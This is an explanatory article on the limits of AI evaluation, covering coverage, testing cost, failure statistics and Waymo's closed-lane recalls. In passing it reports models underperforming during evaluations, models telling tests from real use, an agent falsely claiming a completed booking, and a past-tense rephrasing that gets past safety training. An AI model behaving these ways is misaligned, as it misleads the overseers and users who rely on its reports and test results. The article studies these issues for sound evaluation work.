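# Why AI systems cannot be tested for every use: the cost of evaluation, gaps in coverage and the difficulty of finding what caused a failure

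## What an AI evaluation is and why it cannot test everything

An AI evaluation is a planned set of tests, with a scoring rule, used to support a claim about how an AI system behaves. Developers run evaluations while they build a system and again before they release it. Buyers, regulators and outside laboratories run their own, partly to check what the developer has told them. The claim can be modest (this version answers tax questions better than the last one) or serious (this system will not help a novice make a pathogen). The evaluator tests the system in a limited number of situations and draws a conclusion about many more that nobody tested.

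### The system and its tests

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a neural network whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large number of numerical parameters to training data. Users rarely interact with the model alone. Suppose an airline puts an assistant on its website to change bookings and pay refunds. The airline builds a scaffold around the model, which is software that supplies instructions, tools such as a flight search and a refund function, a memory of the conversation, and limits. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which works through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to their results. The outcome also depends on the passenger and the setting, including the language of the request, the fare rules in force, and events such as a snowstorm that has cancelled half the day's flights. Any of these can cause a wrong refund. For example, the training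 data may contain outdated baggage rules, or the passenger may type the wrong booking number.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent and the deployed system, which includes the people who operate it and their organisation. Some behaviour appears only in the deployed system, so good results for the model alone may not hold there. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) makes a similar point about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks that many evaluators share. A benchmark of the model misses faults in data collection and in the connections between subsystems.

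A deployment case is one situation the system can meet in use, made up of a user, a request, a setting, and the available tools and data. A test case imitates a deployment case and defines what counts as success. A run is one complete attempt at a test case, and the grader is the person, program or model that decides whether the run passed. A grader can reach the wrong verdict by checking the wrong evidence. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader that reads only the final message would pass that run.

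Suppose the airline's assistant passes 480 of 500 runs. Its score is 96%, and its failure rate in the tests is 4%. The failure rate is the fraction of uses in which the system does something its specification rules out. To claim that passengers will see the same rate, the airline also has to believe that the 500 test cases resemble what passengers ask, that the grader judged correctly, and that the assistant on the website has the same model, tools and instructions as the one tested. Richard and colleagues treat this argument, which connects the evidence to the claim, as a separate part of any case for trusting a system, and they consider it the weak part for agents.

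### Counting the possible inputs

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 100,000 choices for the first position, 100,000 for the second, and so on. The number of inputs exactly 20 tokens long, roughly one sentence, is therefore

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰.

A machine that had run a billion tests every second since the universe began, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶ tests.

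Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, 10⁴⁰ sensible ones would remain. An evaluator cannot ignore the gibberish either. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026), which makes a similar argument from combinations of words, points out that nonsense can also trigger undesirable output, as it does in some jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards). Real requests are also much longer than 20 tokens, and part of an agent's input is text that its tools return during the run, which no tester wrote.

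A large number of possible inputs does not by itself make a system impossible to test well. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, about 3 × 10³⁸, and engineers trust such programs after testing a tiny fraction of them. Whether a sample is enough depends on how well the results for tested inputs predict the results for untested ones.

### Why one test stands for many in ordinary software

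A conventional program for baggage fees might let bags up to 23 kg travel free and charge €60 for heavier ones. A tester might try only 10, 23, 23.1 and 40 kg. The written rule puts every weight up to 23 kg in one class, and the code handles them all in the same branch, so testing a 10 kg bag also covers an 11 kg bag. Testers call this equivalence partitioning. Concentrating on the edges of the classes, where programmers tend to make mistakes, is called boundary value analysis.

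Testers can also measure which parts of the code their tests have exercised. For life-critical aviation software, the usual standard is modified condition/decision coverage. It requires tests that produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome independently of the others. According to *Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), meeting this standard typically takes 85% to 90% or more of the software development budget. Thorough testing was expensive long before AI, but it gave testers a definite result about the program's logic.

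Specifications and code are less useful for testing a learned system than for testing conventional software. Dola and colleagues observe that neural networks lack the input specification a tester would use to divide inputs into classes. The code helps little because a network's behaviour depends on its parameters, and a handful of inputs can execute every line of the program that runs it. Researchers have tried counting the artificial neurons that a test set activates, but NIST considers it far from clear that this number has much to do with safety.

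Richard and colleagues show how a plausible way of grouping test cases can fail. In their example, a military planning agent proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit changing support areas. The other is screening the main force, and the agent would pull it away an hour before the attack. A tester who files both proposals under "reassign a unit" and samples only one may miss the dangerous one.

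Results on similar cases still provide some evidence. An assistant that has handled 500 refund requests well will probably handle the next ordinary one well too. But successes and failures are both only statistical evidence. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that labels a cat as a dog. The developer cannot trace the error to a line of code and correct it, and the single error does not show that the classifier is defective, because every such system makes some errors. The developer can tell whether the classifier is good enough only by measuring how often it errs over many suitably chosen images.

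An AI system can also pass a test on one run and fail the same test on the next, even with temperature, the setting that controls deliberate randomness, at zero. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) attributes this partly to the way providers process requests in batches. A single pass therefore doesn't prove that the system will reliably handle even the case tested. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row.

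Average accuracy can hide whether an agent fails predictably. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) contrasts an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks with one of equal accuracy that fails unpredictably. Suppose both score 70% on 100 tasks. The first passes the same 70 tasks every time, so its owner can route the other 30 to a human. If the second has a 70% chance of passing each task, it will pass only about 17 tasks in all five of five runs (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and its owner has no fixed set of failures to route to a human. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by taking each task's success rate p over repeated runs, computing (2p − 1)², and averaging over tasks. With enough runs, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.16. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that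 recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, a broader score that includes this measure of consistency.

### How coverage, cost and diagnosis feed one another

Coverage is the share of deployment cases, or of a stated set of conditions, that the tests include. Coverage of all possible inputs is practically zero, so evaluators use a stated set of conditions. The airline might list 10 kinds of request, 5 languages and 4 kinds of passenger, which makes 200 combinations. Testing each combination five times takes 1,000 runs. If 3% fail, someone has to read 30 failed runs, which takes 15 hours at half an hour each.

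Suppose an engineer then notices that the assistant behaves oddly when the booking system is slow, and adds three states of that system to the list. The plan grows to 600 combinations and 3,000 runs, with 90 failures that take 45 hours to read. Machine time also grows. *STELLAR* (2026), which presents a tool for finding failures with fewer tests, estimates that one large test collection would take more than 20 days of continuous running at five seconds a test.

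Difficulty diagnosing failures also makes gaps in coverage harder to close. When a refund in Portuguese fails on a day with delays, the cause may be the language, the delay or chance, and evaluators need more runs to tell which. Until they know, they can't tell which similar cases share the fault. Repairing the fault then changes the assistant, so some earlier passes no longer apply and the airline has to repeat those tests. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, the Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) report that developers of coding agents often see a benchmark score move by a few percentage points without knowing why, and that finding out is costly. If evaluators skip that investigation, the score alone doesn't show them what to test next.

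There is no settled view on how far an evaluator may cut back testing. The International Network's guide advises weighing thoroughness against cost, but does not specify whether a version of a test that uses less computing still counts as good practice.

### The gap between tests and use

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) told the US Air Force that deployed models were certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between performance in tests before release and performance in the real world, and attributes it to three limitations.

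Many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to measure. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low, since models in some experiments have performed below their ability during evaluations. Adding more questions of the same kind would not correct either error.

Benchmark scores also poorly predict how models behave in use. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned (further trained) language models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. The example seems to me to support the narrower conclusion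 that standard benchmarks missed these errors. A suitable test could have caught them, since the researchers detected them in a study.

Testers also cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. For example, putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get past a model's safety training. Testers can easily check for this rephrasing once someone has thought of it, but not for those nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to find a risk through red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, does not show that the risk is low. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens even a well-chosen test.

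### Three aims that need different tests

No evaluation can cover everything, so evaluators have to design each one around what they want to know. Ranking AI systems, estimating a failure rate and ruling out a catastrophic failure require different test cases, and a set built for one purpose can mislead when used for another.

To rank AI systems, an evaluator gives them the same tasks, scores them by the same rule and compares the results. Tasks that every system passes or every system fails do not help to rank them, so a good ranking set favours tasks of medium difficulty. This makes its scores a poor guide to everyday performance. A system can fail most of a deliberately hard benchmark and still serve nearly all of its users well.

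Estimating a failure rate requires test cases in the same proportions as in real use. These proportions are called the deployment distribution. Wiesbrock shows how much the result depends on them, using the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs correctly calculates 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs correctly calculates 86%. At Germany's approximate ratio of four cats to every three dogs, accuracy is 90.7%.

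The mix of images can even change which classifier ranks higher. A second classifier that recognises 88% of cats and 92% of dogs would score 88.4% on the first tester's images, below the first classifier's 94%, but 91.6% on the second tester's images, above the first classifier's 86%. One system ranks at least as high as another on every mix only when it is at least as good on every kind of case.

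The acceptable accuracy rate also depends on the use. The Princeton comment suggests that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that assists a person but too low for one that acts alone.

An average score is nearly useless for assessing the risk of catastrophic failure. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look excellent on average. Evaluators concerned with catastrophic failures search for the worst case instead of sampling typical ones. If a red team makes 400 hostile attempts on the airline's assistant and extracts 12 improper refunds, the airline learns that such refunds are possible and how to provoke them, but the red team's 3% success rate is not an estimate of the share of passengers who will receive one.

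A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, and when the tolerable failure rate is tiny, showing that a system meets it takes a very large number of uneventful runs. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A single aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to log those hours. Aviation engineers therefore analyse the design as well as testing it, but that analysis is largely missing for AI models. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Some of the assurance has to come from outside the model. The airline can write its refund function to block any payment above the ticket price, whatever amount the model submits, and test that function the way it tests the baggage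 charge.

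## Describing the situations the system will meet

A testable claim about an AI system specifies the users, the tasks, the conditions, the excluded uses and what counts as a failure. "The airline's assistant works" is too vague for any result to contradict. The airline might instead claim that when passengers with individual bookings write in a language its website offers, the assistant makes the change or pays the refund that the current fare rules allow, including on days with heavy delays. Group bookings are excluded, and the assistant hands them to a human. The assistant fails if it pays the wrong amount, refuses a refund that is due, or reports a change that is not in the database.

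Each part of this claim affects the tests. The evaluator now has to simulate days with heavy delays. The exclusion also needs test cases to check that the assistant hands over passengers with group bookings, since they will write to it anyway. The definition of failure determines what the grader counts as a failure. Under this wording, an assistant that pays the right refund after 40 minutes of questions passes, so an airline that considers this too slow has to add a time limit.

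### From concerns to things an evaluator can observe

Often, the people who do the work know which conditions matter and evaluators don't. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a procedure for collecting that knowledge and turning it into constructs, which are named and defined properties that an evaluator can look for. In the paper's hypothetical example, a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees wants software to help it hire rail operations controllers, a safety-critical job, in 20 regions. The software ranks applicants before interviews, and a chatbot answers recruiters' questions about them.

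The operator first gathers procurement papers, hiring policies, legal obligations, and a list of the people who will choose the tool, use it or be affected by it, including applicants. The team then interviews recruiters, managers and senior leaders, maps the hiring process, and has selected staff try a mock-up. Language models can summarise the documents, but Holmes and colleagues expect that the team will usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only through direct contact with staff. The team sorts what it hears into constructs, such as "productivity" for whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and "over-reliance" for the worry that staff will depend on it and lose their skills.

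The result is a document called a Context Brief. In the rail example, it records that recruiters may accept, override or escalate a ranking, and that they have begun to trust the top-ranked applicants by default. It also describes linking mechanisms, which are plausible routes from the tool's behaviour to an outcome. For example, hurried recruiters may follow a ranking that gives too little weight to managing disruption, a skill that controllers need. The brief also lists what nobody yet knows, such as how often recruiters override the ranking and whether anyone records the overrides.

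It also separates the questions that a computer test can settle from those that require watching people at work. The operator can check on a computer whether the ranking changes when only the applicant's name is changed. Over-reliance depends on the recruiter as well as the tool, so the operator has to observe recruiters using the tool.

The operator still has to turn the brief into a test. To measure over-reliance, it might put a plainly unsuitable applicant at the top of 50 mock shortlists and count how often recruiters leave that person there. It would then have to decide whether 5 times out of 50 is acceptable. There is no evidence yet that evaluators who follow the procedure find more failures than those who don't. Holmes and colleagues call for the procedure to be applied in real deployments, and they warn that many organisations lack the expertise to run the interviews well or keep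 documents too incomplete to start from.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Suppose the airline's description yields ten conditions, such as language, fare type and kind of request, and the evaluator picks four values of each to test. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At five seconds a run, testing each once would take about 61 days.

Combinatorial testing has a smaller target, measured by t-way coverage, which is the share of all combinations of values of any t conditions that appear in at least one test. With k conditions of v values each, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ such combinations, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t conditions from k. For pairs (t = 2), the airline has 45 × 16 = 720 combinations to cover. Each test sets all ten conditions and so covers 45 of these combinations, which means that covering all 720 takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests.

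Twenty-eight tests are enough. The evaluator numbers each condition's values 1 to 4 and uses a standard design that covers every pair of values among the first five conditions in 16 tests. In each of those tests, the sixth condition takes the same value as the first, the seventh the same value as the second, and so on. This leaves out only the pairs in which a condition and its copy have different values. The evaluator covers those with 12 more tests, in which the first five conditions all take one value and the last five all take another. There are 4 × 3 ways to choose the two values. Choosing 28 tests at random would cover about 84% of the pairs on average.

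| Conditions that interact (t) | Combinations to cover | Lower limit on the number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 720 | 16 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 64 |
| 4 | 53,760 | 256 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

The method works well when a failure depends on only a few conditions occurring together. If the assistant miscalculates refunds whenever the request is in Portuguese and the flight is delayed, at least one of the 28 tests will include that pair, whatever the other eight conditions are. If the failure also requires a partly used ticket, the tests are no longer guaranteed to include the combination, because 28 tests can cover at most 44% of the three-way combinations.

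For AI systems, even the guarantee for pairs is weaker, because a test can include a faulty pair and still pass. If the assistant fails in 30% of runs with that pair, a single run misses the fault 70% of the time. Running every test five times takes 140 runs and reduces the chance of missing it to about 17% (0.7⁵), even if only one test contains the pair. When a test fails, any of the 45 pairs it contains could be the cause. Because the tests are not chosen to match how often each situation occurs in deployment, the share that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use.

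Combining the listed conditions will not reveal one that nobody listed, such as a slow booking system. Once someone thinks of it, the new condition is easy to add. An eleventh condition with four values quadruples the full set of combinations to about 4.2 million but adds only 160 pairs. Spending an afternoon asking the airline's call-centre staff what goes wrong may therefore improve the plan more than running another thousand tests of the old list.

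### What scripted users leave out

User behaviour is especially hard to list. People phrase the same need differently, misread answers, adapt the output to some other purpose, or give up. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, call this variety "user entropy". They argue for FRAME, the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation at Virginia State University, which is also the project behind the work on context specification.

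They object to scripted tests because a fixed set of prompts and interaction patterns removes most of this variety. Scripts can expose specific bugs, but they can miss effects that build up, such as growing reliance on the system. Scripts also end at the model's reply. If a chatbot invents a baggage rule, the harm depends on whether the passenger notices the error, checks the rule, or pays for a bag because of it.

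FRAME plans to have thousands of remote participants work through realistic scenarios while scripted chatbot sessions run through the same ones. The project would log whether participants ignored the system, overrode its advice or went back to their old way of working. Human scorers and a language model would then label both sets of records by the same rules. Comparing the two sets would measure how much the scripts leave out, which is the best feature of the design. But Schwartz and Waters report no trial results, so that amount is still unknown. They do cite a field study of a workplace where generative AI led employees to handle more tasks at once and work more intensely instead of freeing up their time. The study is a good reason not to infer time savings from a capability score, but it does not show how many failures a well-written script would miss.

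Schwartz and Waters call standing panels "resource-intensive" but give no price. As a rough illustration, paying 2,000 people $20 an hour for half an hour each would cost $20,000 in wages, before recruitment and analysis, and a new version of the system might require the whole panel again. FRAME's solution is to run the panels centrally and charge organisations for sponsoring trials or licensing results. Sharing should lower the price for each organisation but make the trials less realistic, because participants work in a sandbox on stand-in scenarios. Someone playing a stranded passenger does not face the same stakes as a real one. An airline that already has records of real conversations can also use those.

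### Stating what the records can prove

Records of real use contain the variety that scripts lack, but companies and regulators usually collect them for purposes other than evaluation. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before using such records to compare systems. The contract defines the event, the ability that the event stands for, the exposure (how many opportunities the event had to occur), the domain in which the claim holds, and the comparator. It also states how the events came to be recorded and who controls the data.

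Under California's earlier reporting rules, companies testing automated cars reported their mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves automated mode. Suppose company A reports 20 disengagements in 100,000 miles and company B reports 5 in 10,000. B's rate is higher, at 0.5 per thousand miles against A's 0.2, but this doesn't establish that its cars are less safe. Companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so B may have tested in a crowded city centre and A in quiet suburbs. The link between disengagements and safety is also uncertain, since B may have told its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of doubt.

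The crash reports that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects record an event closer to actual harm, but they don't show how much each company's cars were driven. A company with more cars on the road will therefore tend to report more crashes even if each car is just as safe. Several reports can also describe the same crash. A study by Kusano and colleagues did account for distance, comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by the robotaxi company Waymo without a human driver to benchmarks for human drivers. Its conclusion applies only to the roads and conditions that the benchmarks matched.

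That study relied on Waymo's own mileage data, and Waymo has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues consider this a general problem, because the operator often holds the only complete record of exposure. They recommend open methods and, where feasible, independent replication rather than excluding operators, which would make many evaluations impossible. They also want developers to decide what to log before release, because missing records may be impossible to reconstruct later. For example, an airline that keeps only complaints about refunds cannot later work out how many requests the assistant handled correctly. The contract is a conceptual proposal, and Lin and colleagues leave open how well it transfers beyond driving.

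### Closed lanes on the freeway

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three of the cars had entered an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November, and that a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every market.

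By then Waymo had known about the problem for months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which records the company's account from July, lists 13 earlier entries into freeway construction zones. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs. On 18 May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked closed lanes. The report attributes the defect to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo changed the software to correct both faults and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

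Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three came after another software update, which Waymo had made on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. It was still working on a remedy when it announced a new recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In the meantime, it no longer allows the cars to drive on freeways.

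None of these accounts shows why the summer's repair was not enough. The new software may have failed on the closures it was meant to handle, or the autumn's closures may have differed from the earlier ones. The accounts also do not describe Waymo's tests, so they are not evidence that the company never tested closed lanes.

The July report shows why listing a condition is only a start. One of its stated causes is an interaction between a closed lane and some other hazard that the car is trying to avoid. A test plan that covers every pair of conditions would include this one if both were on the list. But if the list has a single value for "construction zone", a test with a ramp sign would also count as covering a gap between cones, even though the car might respond correctly to the sign and still drive through the gap.

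Eleven incidents in 40 days also do not give a failure rate without a count of the closed lanes the cars met. The cars entered 5.5% of them if they met 200 in that time, but 0.055% if they met 20,000. Miles driven would be a poor substitute for that count, and so would Waymo's overall crash statistics, since none of these entries was a crash. Potter reports that the California regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways. Testing that requires specifying how many closed lanes the cars must meet, of which kinds, and how many they may enter.

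## Calculating how many tests a safety claim needs

Suppose a regulator decides that a driverless car may enter at most 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes it meets. A car that errs at exactly this rate avoids any one closed lane with probability 0.999, and avoids n in a row with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 100 closed lanes that probability is about 90%, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that a car meets the limit. For 3,000 it is about 5%, and it is lower still for a car that errs more often than the limit allows.

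### The zero-failure bound

In general, a system with failure rate p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator chooses a confidence level C, usually 95%, and finds the failure rate at which this probability equals 1 − C. That rate is the zero-failure bound, the highest failure rate still compatible, at the chosen confidence, with n tests and no failures. Solving for n gives

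n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, 95% confidence requires about 3/p tests with no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests at 95% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If the airline's assistant passed all 500 of its runs, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.6%, so it could still fail on 6 in every 1,000 requests.

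The 95% describes the method, not the particular system. If many evaluators each ran 2,995 tests on systems that fail exactly 1 time in 1,000, about 5% of them would see no failure and wrongly accept the system. A system with a clean record does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be below the limit before testing.

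### When a test fails

One failure does not sink the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive. The probability of seeing at most one failure in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If one test fails, it takes about 4.74/p tests to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 4,740 tests, instead of the 3,000 needed with no failures. With two failures it takes about 6,300, and with ten about 17,000. An evaluator who stops at 3,000 tests with one failure can claim only a rate below about 1 in 630.

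Planning 3,000 tests and adding the other 1,740 only if one fails gives a bad system two chances to pass. A system right at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so the evaluator has to set the stopping rule in advance and account for it in the calculation.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many good systems. A system that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 tests. Running 4,740 tests and allowing one failure reduces the chance of rejecting this system to about 8%. A developer who expects a failure rate well below the limit may find the extra tests worthwhile.

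### Estimating a rate and comparing two systems

If the airline wants to know the failure rate itself, for instance to budget for compensation, it needs failures to count. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, use the fact that a count of x rare events has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a share of the count. Estimating a rate to within 20% therefore takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. At 1 failure in 1,000 tests, the airline needs about 96,000 tests to see that many, which is 32 times the number for the zero-failure bound. Halving the margin to 10% quadruples the number of tests to about 384,000.

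Comparing systems takes even more tests when the difference is small. Suppose the current assistant fails in 1 of 1,000 uses, and a new version fails in 0.8 of 1,000. If the airline already knows the current rate p₀ exactly, the number of tests that the new version, with rate p₁, needs is

n = p₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (p₀ − p₁))² ≈ 124,000.

The 1.645 limits the chance of declaring a nonexistent improvement to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the airline has to measure the current version too, the standard formula for two separate samples gives about 278,000 tests for each version. A difference of one failure after a few thousand tests of each version is almost no evidence of which is better.

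### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before anyone evaluated language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one unit under test, or 114 years with 10,000 units. A good estimate would take even longer because it requires more than one failure.

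Developers normally repair a program each time it fails, so it might be possible to predict the final failure rate from the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. They fitted a curve to the six values and extended it to the target, assuming ten inputs a second. On this curve, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

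Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that run slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use but can process ten a second in testing, the expected test time for the same target falls to 1.32 years. Many AI systems that work with text have some of this advantage, since a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

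In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini examined how much confidence in future performance a clean test record justifies, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an evaluator initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the next m tests also pass is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 clean tests, the chance of another 3,000 without a failure is only about one half. An evaluator with good prior reasons to trust the system can claim more, but the claim then depends partly on those reasons, which need their own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining testing with other kinds of evidence raises the reliability that engineers can demonstrate, but not enough to meet the most demanding targets.

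### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. At 95% confidence,

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour covers 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need 12.5 years without a single death to finish the test. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for injuries and crashes, which are far more frequent. They also made it for the harder tasks of estimating the rate and showing an improvement.

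| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

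At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. The researchers concluded that developers could not prove the safety of driverless cars by test-driving them before release, at least for deaths and injuries. Their calculations treated the death rate for human drivers as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Allowing for uncertainty about that rate would raise the required mileage further.

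### What 271 million miles can show

Ten years later, Waymo has driven nearly that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Waymo's cars were in clearly fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Over the whole distance, that is about 180 crashes, where the benchmark rate would give about 1,020. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the published reduction of 95%, or 55 crashes, implies about 3 crashes where the benchmark rate would give 58. With three events observed, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.75, so if the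 benchmark is right, Waymo's rate of these crashes is at most about 13% of the human rate.

Deaths are different because so few would be expected. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, there would be about 3 deaths in 271.3 million miles. A record with none would put the upper limit on the fleet's death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate, and a single death would raise it to about 1.75. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still have a 77% chance of at least one death over that distance, so it would probably fail to prove that it was safer. The national rate is only a rough guide, since it includes freeways and counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. But Waymo, using its own local benchmarks, also says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them only together with serious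 injuries.

A count of zero is weak evidence of safety when few events were expected. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in crashes with serious injury or death for both Atlanta and Austin. In Atlanta, the benchmark of 0.22 such crashes per million miles predicts only 1.9 over the 8.6 million miles driven, and average human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. The evidence is good in Austin, where the benchmark predicts about 3.6 over 21 million miles and the chance of none is under 3%.

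The miles came from carrying passengers. An earlier analysis by Waymo (2026) covered more than 220 million miles through March, so the company added about 50 million in the next three months, roughly nine times what the imagined fleet of 100 test cars would drive in that time. It could do so only because regulators had already let it operate. This fits what Kalra and Paddock expected, which is why they recommended pilot studies. Waymo says it uses a separate safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, then checks those decisions against the crash record.

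The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a statistical result, so the low injury rate on city streets has no bearing on the closed-lane incidents.

### What the calculation assumes

The number 3/p is valid only if the tests are independent, the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real use, the grader judges correctly and the system stays the same. AI evaluations often violate all four conditions.

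Near-duplicate prompts are not independent tests. Suppose the airline writes 300 requests and has a language model reword each one ten times, for 3,000 test cases. If all ten wordings of a request always pass or fail together, the airline has in effect run only 300 tests, and a clean record gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1% instead of 0.1%. Usually a reworded prompt adds some information, but less than a new request, so the correct bound lies between these two figures. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20% after small changes in the prompt's formatting.

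A standard approximation from survey statistics divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and ρ = 0.5, the 3,000 tests are equivalent to about 545 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.55%. If every test passes, the evaluator cannot measure ρ because the results do not vary. The evaluator then has to estimate ρ from an earlier version of the system that failed some tests, or cautiously assume that ρ = 1 and count only the 300 original requests.

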